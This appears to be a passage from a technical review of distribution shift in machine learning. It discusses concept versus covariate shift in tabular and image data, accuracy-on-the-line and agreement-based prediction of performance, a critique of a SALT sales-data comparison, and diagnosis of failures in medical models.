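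To find out where a relationship has changed, Liu and colleagues train one model on each environment's labels, weighting both towards the shared distribution. They then fit a small decision tree to predict where the two models disagree. Between California and Puerto Rico, the biggest differences were among college-educated people in management, business and educational work. Knowing this is more useful than knowing that 89% of the loss is concept shift, because a developer could collect new labels for that group first.

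### Pictures and tables

The WhyShift results seem to undermine the Ye et al. (2022) framework, which assumes that the labelling rule, $p(y\mid x)$, never changes. If changes in that rule cause most large performance losses, the framework would leave out the main problem.

Liu and colleagues explain that a person labels most pictures by looking at them, so the image contains nearly everything that determines the label. People in another country still call a giraffe a giraffe. In a table, the label is usually a real-world outcome, and the columns record only some of its causes. For example, a person's income depends on the local economy, which isn't recorded on the census form. Zeng and colleagues likewise describe changes in the inputs as the dominant type of shift in image data.

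This defence is convincing for everyday photographs but doesn't cover all images. Liu and colleagues make an exception for severe labelling noise. Medical images raise a further problem because their labels may come from a biopsy or a later diagnosis, and so can depend on things the scan doesn't show, just as income depends on things the census doesn't record.

The two kinds of shift are also more alike than their names suggest. A table with missing columns resembles the cows and camels example when a model uses only the background. However, a network can learn to use the animal because it is in the picture, while no training method can recover a column that nobody recorded.

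### Accuracy on the line

Some researchers ignore the type of shift and predict a model's accuracy from the accuracies of other models. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) plotted the accuracy of many models on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data. The points lay close to a straight line on many datasets, including variants of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10 (a collection of small photographs), FMoW, iWildCam and an artificial task of judging the pose of objects. The pattern held across network designs, settings, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

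The models still lost accuracy under the shift, but the loss was predictable. Once the line has been fitted to a few models, a new model's accuracy on familiar data gives a good estimate of its accuracy on shifted data. Improving a model on familiar data also tends to improve it under the shift.

The pattern was weaker for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for Camelyon17. Ye and colleagues measured almost no correlation shift in Camelyon17, while FMoW and iWildCam also involve new times or places. So the exceptions don't correspond neatly to the division between diversity and correlation shift. Miller and colleagues offer a theory based on normally distributed data, in which the pattern's strength depends on how the covariance of the inputs changes.

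Liu and colleagues found that the pattern weakens under concept shift. They measured its strength by $R^2$, the share of the variation in test accuracy that a straight line accounts for. $R^2$ was 0.84 for the change in ages and 0.75 for the change from 2010 to 2017, two settings where changed inputs caused most of the loss. It was between 0.04 and 0.51 in the other five settings. But among those five, the taxi data had the highest share of concept shift and also the highest $R^2$, so more concept shift doesn't always mean a weaker pattern.

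The colour example shows why the pattern can break down. In that model, test accuracy equals training accuracy minus $0.8\,r$, where $r$ is the reliance on colour. If every network relies on colour equally and they differ only in how well they recognise shapes, $r$ is constant and the points form a perfect rising line. If they all recognise shapes equally well, with 75% accuracy, but differ in their reliance on colour, the line falls:

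| Reliance on colour, $r$ | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 82.5% | 42.5% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% |

A mixture of both kinds of difference produces a scattered cloud of points. Something similar could happen with tabular data, where one model might gain accuracy in California from a pattern that holds everywhere and another from a pattern that holds only in California.

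Salaudeen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that if higher accuracy in training reliably goes with higher accuracy at test, then whatever the better models learned was not harmful under the shift. A benchmark where the two accuracies rise closely together may therefore not test whether models avoid spurious correlations. This extends their earlier condition that a dataset is a useful test of causal methods only if the spurious correlation reverses or becomes weak enough.

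The argument justifies suspicion, but a rising line doesn't prove that the models are unharmed by spurious correlations. In the colour example, networks that all follow colour for half the digits lie on a perfect rising line, yet each loses 40 points to a spurious correlation. A researcher would see the problem only by including models that rely on colour to different degrees.

Accuracy on shifted data can also fall as accuracy on familiar data rises without a reversed correlation. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that noisy labels combined with nuisance features, meaning inputs with no bearing on the label, can be enough to cause this. They also prove a lower limit on a linear classifier's test error under certain conditions on the noise and the nuisance features. Neither diversity shift nor correlation shift measures the amount of label noise, so two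 datasets could have the same scores and still differ in how well familiar accuracy predicts shifted accuracy.

### Predicting the loss without labels

The straight line is most useful if a developer can find it without labels from the new environment. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes using how often two networks give the same answer, which can be calculated from inputs alone. Where this agreement on familiar and shifted data follows a straight line, accuracy tends to follow one too, with a similar slope. The developer can then fit the agreement line and use it to estimate accuracy in the new environment.

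Agreement can't predict accuracy under every type of shift. Unlabelled inputs can't reveal a concept shift that leaves $p(x)$ unchanged, so agreement would stay the same even if accuracy collapsed. The same is true of any method that uses only a model's outputs on unlabelled inputs. Such methods have to assume something about the type of shift, and the WhyShift results suggest that the convenient assumption, that $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same, is often false for tabular data.

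*ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods for predicting a model's accuracy without labels, using the same datasets and trained models for every method. Earlier tests used inconsistent procedures and covered few kinds of real shift, so their success rates are hard to compare.

### The same inputs, very different losses

A January 2026 comparison used SALT, a collection of business sales records, to test models on eight tasks across the same event, the COVID-19 pandemic. It trained the models on records from before the pandemic and tested them on later ones. Each task was to fill in a missing field of an order or of an item within an order.

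The comparison covers two kinds of failure: a change in ordinary accuracy and a loss of coverage. Here the model gives a set of possible answers, and coverage is how often that set contains the right one, with a target of 90%.

| Field to fill in | Covariate score | Change in accuracy, as printed | Loss of coverage | Assigned type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant (item) | 0.86 | −8.7 | 10.6 | Covariate |
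| Shipping point (item) | 0.86 | +13.1 | 18.5 | Covariate and concept |
| Delivery terms (item) | 0.86 | +63.4 | 11.3 | Covariate and concept |
| Shipping condition (order) | 0.50 | +11.9 | 71.6 | Covariate and concept |
| Delivery terms (order) | 0.50 | +7.6 | 8.5 | Covariate and concept |
| Payment terms (order) | 0.50 | +4.0 | 77.1 | Covariate |
| Sales group (order) | 0.50 | +1.0 | 71.2 | Covariate |
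| Sales office (order) | 0.50 | −0.2 | 0.1 | Covariate |

Three tasks have the same covariate score, 0.86, but their changes in accuracy span 72 points. The scores match because they use the same seven input columns, six of which changed, and 6/7 is 0.86. A score calculated only from the inputs can't differ between tasks that share them, so it can't explain why accuracy falls more on one task than another.

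It is unclear which tasks lost accuracy. The accuracy column is headed "drop", which would make +63.4 a large loss. But the accompanying note defines the figure as test accuracy minus validation accuracy, which would make +63.4 a large gain, and the discussion also treats positive numbers as gains.

The "concept" tag appears to be based on the changes in accuracy themselves. All four tasks at +7.6 or above have the tag, and none of the four at +4.0 or below does. Neither the covariate score nor the measured change in label proportions separates the two groups in this way. If the tag was assigned because accuracy had changed, it can't also predict the change. This reading also suggests that the positive figures are losses, because it would be odd to infer concept shift from improvements and ignore the one clear decline.

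Ranking the tasks by coverage gives a different order. The sales-group task has an accuracy figure of only +1.0 and no concept tag, yet its coverage fell by 71.2 points. A developer who wants to know how badly a model will fail has to decide first which kind of failure matters.

### Failures in medicine

Medicine has well-known cases of models that performed worse in use than expected, but researchers seem to have diagnosed few of them by type of shift. Cai and colleagues cite the sepsis model made by Epic, a supplier of medical-records software. Hundreds of US hospitals used it to estimate patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues found that it performed "substantially worse" than the company had claimed. Cai and colleagues mention the case as motivation but don't apply their decomposition to it.

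Outsiders would find that difficult because the decomposition needs inputs and labels from both environments, and a hospital that buys a model usually has only its own. Without the developer's data, it can't tell whether its patients are of a kind that was rare in the training data or whether the same records imply a different risk. The original performance claim might also have been too optimistic, in which case part of the gap wouldn't be due to a shift.

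The diagnosis of the chest X-ray model discussed earlier is closer to complete, because researchers traced the model's unequal accuracy for men and women to chest drains and ECG wires. If they had known only that the problem was a spurious correlation, they would not have known what to balance in the data.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents SHIFT, a method for this more specific kind of diagnosis. It uses statistical tests to look for subgroups on which the model's performance has fallen sharply, and then for the variables responsible. The reasoning is that many real shifts involve only a few variables, so a developer can make targeted fixes. Earlier methods for tracing a loss to particular variables often required a known causal graph, simple statistical relationships or unrealistically large datasets.

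An average error rate can hide which groups are affected. In the surgery example, the overall error rate rose by 19.5 points, but it rose only for old patients, from 20% to 35%. A hospital with those figures could keep using the model for young patients while it collected new data on older ones.
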